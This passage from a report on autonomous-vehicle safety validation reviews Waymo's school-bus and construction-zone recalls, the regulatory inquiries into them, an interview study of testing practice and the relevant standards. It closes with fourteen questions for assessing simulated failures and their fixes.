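| 22 September | first known incident: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| October | engineers investigate a rising number of incidents and identify the behaviour |
| 30 October | a Waymo safety committee decides to release a fix ahead of schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on every affected car |
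| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

After the fix, the software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. The same update included "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which makes it harder to tell what any single change achieved. The filing's only reference to testing is the phrase "successful validation", with no method, number of tests, results or mention of simulation. There is therefore no basis for blaming simulation for the original failure or for anything that happened after the fix.

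The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. But on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, and noted that most of the incidents it had identified came after the rollout ended. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which also mentions 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

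NHTSA must have counted more incidents than those 25. An NHTSA official had already cited the 19 in Austin in an email to Waymo on 24 November 2025 (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). If five of those and all six in Atlanta came after the fix, that makes only 11 of 25, which is not a majority.

The fix may still have reduced the number of incidents per month, even if most incidents happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the end of the rollout and the new inquiry. For example, if there were 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the 12 months after it, most would have happened after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by three-quarters. Calculating a real rate requires knowing how often the cars met a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA requested that number for every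 vehicle.

At least one later incident seems to have had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus on the morning of 12 January. It then sent a remote assistant the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The software fix may have worked as intended, since the car stopped and waited for an answer, but the assistant gave the wrong one. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. It later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

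So a fix can remove the cause it targets without ending the failures that people care about. In the December filing, Waymo counted 12 citations "related to this behavior", the last of them on 14 November. That is the right count for judging one software change, but a parent would want to know how often the cars pass stopped school buses for any reason. NHTSA's inquiry covers both questions, because the agency will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents.

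Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, criticises Waymo for twice promising that it had fixed a problem that then continued. He also expects that many violations go unrecorded, because not every school bus has a camera. More recently, Waymo has said in its defence that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how often its cars encountered school buses. Schools close for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened in the first known incident.

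Waymo and Austin's school district disagreed partly about the standard the cars had to meet. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure that the cars would obey the law. Waymo declined, although the restriction would have been unusually easy to apply because school hours are known in advance. Axios reported that the company believed its updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations. That could be true, since five other vehicles also passed the bus in the January incident. But "better than human drivers" and "never passes a stopped school bus" are different failure criteria, and a team needs to agree on one with its regulator before it tests the fix.

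### The construction-zone recall

Waymo handled a later problem differently. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place to make its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo then restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes.

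NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in the version Waymo amended on 2 July, attributes the May incidents to cars failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first cause could be a failure of perception and the second is a failure of planning, so correcting only one would leave the other. The remedy addresses both. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may already be in a construction zone, which gives some protection against unknown causes. Waymo combined the software with more remote assistance and operational changes to keep cars out of planned construction zones.

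Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The filing contains nothing about how the company tested it.

| | School buses | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction while Waymo worked on the fix | declined the school district's request | freeway driving restricted |
| Cause given | new predictions combined with an older feature | wrong priorities, missed construction zones, or both |
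| Remedy | software | software, operational changes and remote assistance |
| Published evidence of testing | "successful validation" | none |

The restriction was the safer approach because passengers didn't depend on the new software before Waymo had finished it. That doesn't mean the second fix is better, because Waymo also took measures in April against the failures it had just seen, and a month later its cars entered construction zones in another city by another route.

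### How practitioners decide that testing is enough

Public filings contain little about how companies decide that a system is ready. For *In the Driver's Seat*, published in July 2026, Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people at nine companies for about an hour each. The interviewees included system testers, engineers and managers, and most worked for large vehicle manufacturers.

None of the nine had a single rule for when to stop testing. An engineering manager in Belgium compared results with requirements set before the test campaign. Others considered performance and how many of the relevant scenarios they had covered. Two said they relied partly on experience when the numbers were inconclusive, and two said that time and resources affected how much they tested. An engineer in the UK described releasing a system in phases, each with a mileage target, and checking that it still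 behaved as expected as the mileage increased. A managing director in Japan treated certification tests as a minimum and the record of human drivers as a higher standard.

A Swedish system analyst described organising the evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to the tests that support it. This helps a reader find gaps in the evidence, but the analyst still found it hard to decide how safe the system needs to be.

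Failures that testers couldn't reproduce were a serious problem with no good general solution. A system tester in China described critical failures that appear only occasionally, even under identical conditions, and that take testers, system owners and suppliers a lot of joint effort to investigate. Another interviewee had trouble getting complete logs from vehicles in other regions. A team can't confirm a fix for such a failure with a single clean run. If the failure used to occur in one run out of 50, the team needs about 150 clean runs to be reasonably sure that it has become rarer.

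The UK engineer pointed out that compressing and converting a network to run on the car's computer may change how it behaves. A team that retrains a network therefore has to repeat its tests on the converted version, with the timing it will have in the vehicle.

The study is a useful account of how some practitioners think, but it can't show how common any practice is. The researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through their own contacts and relied on what the interviewees told them, without inspecting any test records. None of the interviewees was based in the United States, so the study is weak evidence about Waymo's methods. Even a random sample of nine companies would have about a 1 in 13 chance of missing a practice that a quarter of the industry uses, and some company may well have a better way of handling irreproducible failures.

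### What rules and standards ask for

Regulators and standards bodies accept simulation as evidence, but they want proof that the simulator suits the purpose. The European Union's regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to assess the credibility of their virtual tests. It closely follows guidelines developed under the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, which look at five properties:

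- capability: what the simulator can model, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well its results match real measurements
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the system and the conditions under assessment

The forum scheduled a vote on a binding global regulation for June 2026, so a team seeking approval should work from the text in force rather than the earlier guidelines.

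ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a shadow causes a neural network to misclassify a camera image. Developers have to identify possible triggering conditions, test how the system responds to them and look for conditions they don't yet know about. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A search for failures turns unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, and a successful fix makes those safe. It is harder to argue that few unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

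UL 4600, a voluntary standard whose third edition dates from 2023, requires a complete safety case. It covers machine learning and the tools used for testing, but the developer must choose and justify the tests. The developer must also track measurements in service that would show whether a claim in the safety case is false. For a robotaxi, one such measurement could be the rate at which it passes stopped school buses.

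In the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which an ML component will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and give evidence that the component will perform well on new data. The developers of the original TaxiNet would probably have had trouble showing that their data were representative, because the training images had too little variety. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with people, not fully autonomous aircraft.

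None of these documents gives a number of simulated runs that is enough on its own. An assessor still has to judge how good the evidence is.

### Questions for an assessor

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about the school buses, is a good model for an assessor. It requests every relevant simulation, test and analysis, finished or planned, with the criteria and conclusions, and copies of the documents, including drafts. For each incident, it asks for the causes and for video showing the car's planned path beside its predictions for other road users. For each design change, it asks for the reason and the software versions before and after.

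An assessor who is presented with simulated failures and their causes could put these questions to the team:

1. **What did the search hold fixed?** It can't find a triggering condition that it never varied.
2. **Which failures did you discard, and why?** A filter for unrealistic or unavoidable crashes can remove real defects.
3. **How often does each failure recur when you repeat the run?** Without this number, a flaky scenario that happens to pass can look like a successful fix.
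4. **Which passing runs contain the suspected cause?** People see patterns in failures that are just as common in passes.
5. **Did a second reviewer reach the same explanation independently?** Reviewers often disagree.
6. **What single change removed the failure?** If the team replaced the output of a whole module, it has not shown that the neural network inside was at fault.
7. **Did you check for a second cause?** Two faults can each be enough to cause a failure, or can cause it only together.
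8. **Which failures and which passes did you test outside the simulator?** Testing only failures can't reveal false confidence.
9. **Where do the probabilities behind your failure rate come from?** More runs can't correct a wrong disturbance model.
10. **Did you test the fix on scenarios that nobody used to design it, including ones that passed before?** The original failures will overstate the repair.
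11. **What else changed in the same update, and which other components use the output of the part you changed?** Waymo's new predictions caused trouble through an older feature.
12. **Is the version you tested the one that will run in the vehicle?** Converting a network for the car's computer can change its behaviour and its timing.
13. **How else could the same outcome happen?** A car that correctly stops for a school bus can still pass it if a remote assistant gives the wrong answer.
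14. **What would show after release that the fix had failed, and who would then restrict operation?** The team should choose the measurement in advance and count the encounters as well as the incidents.
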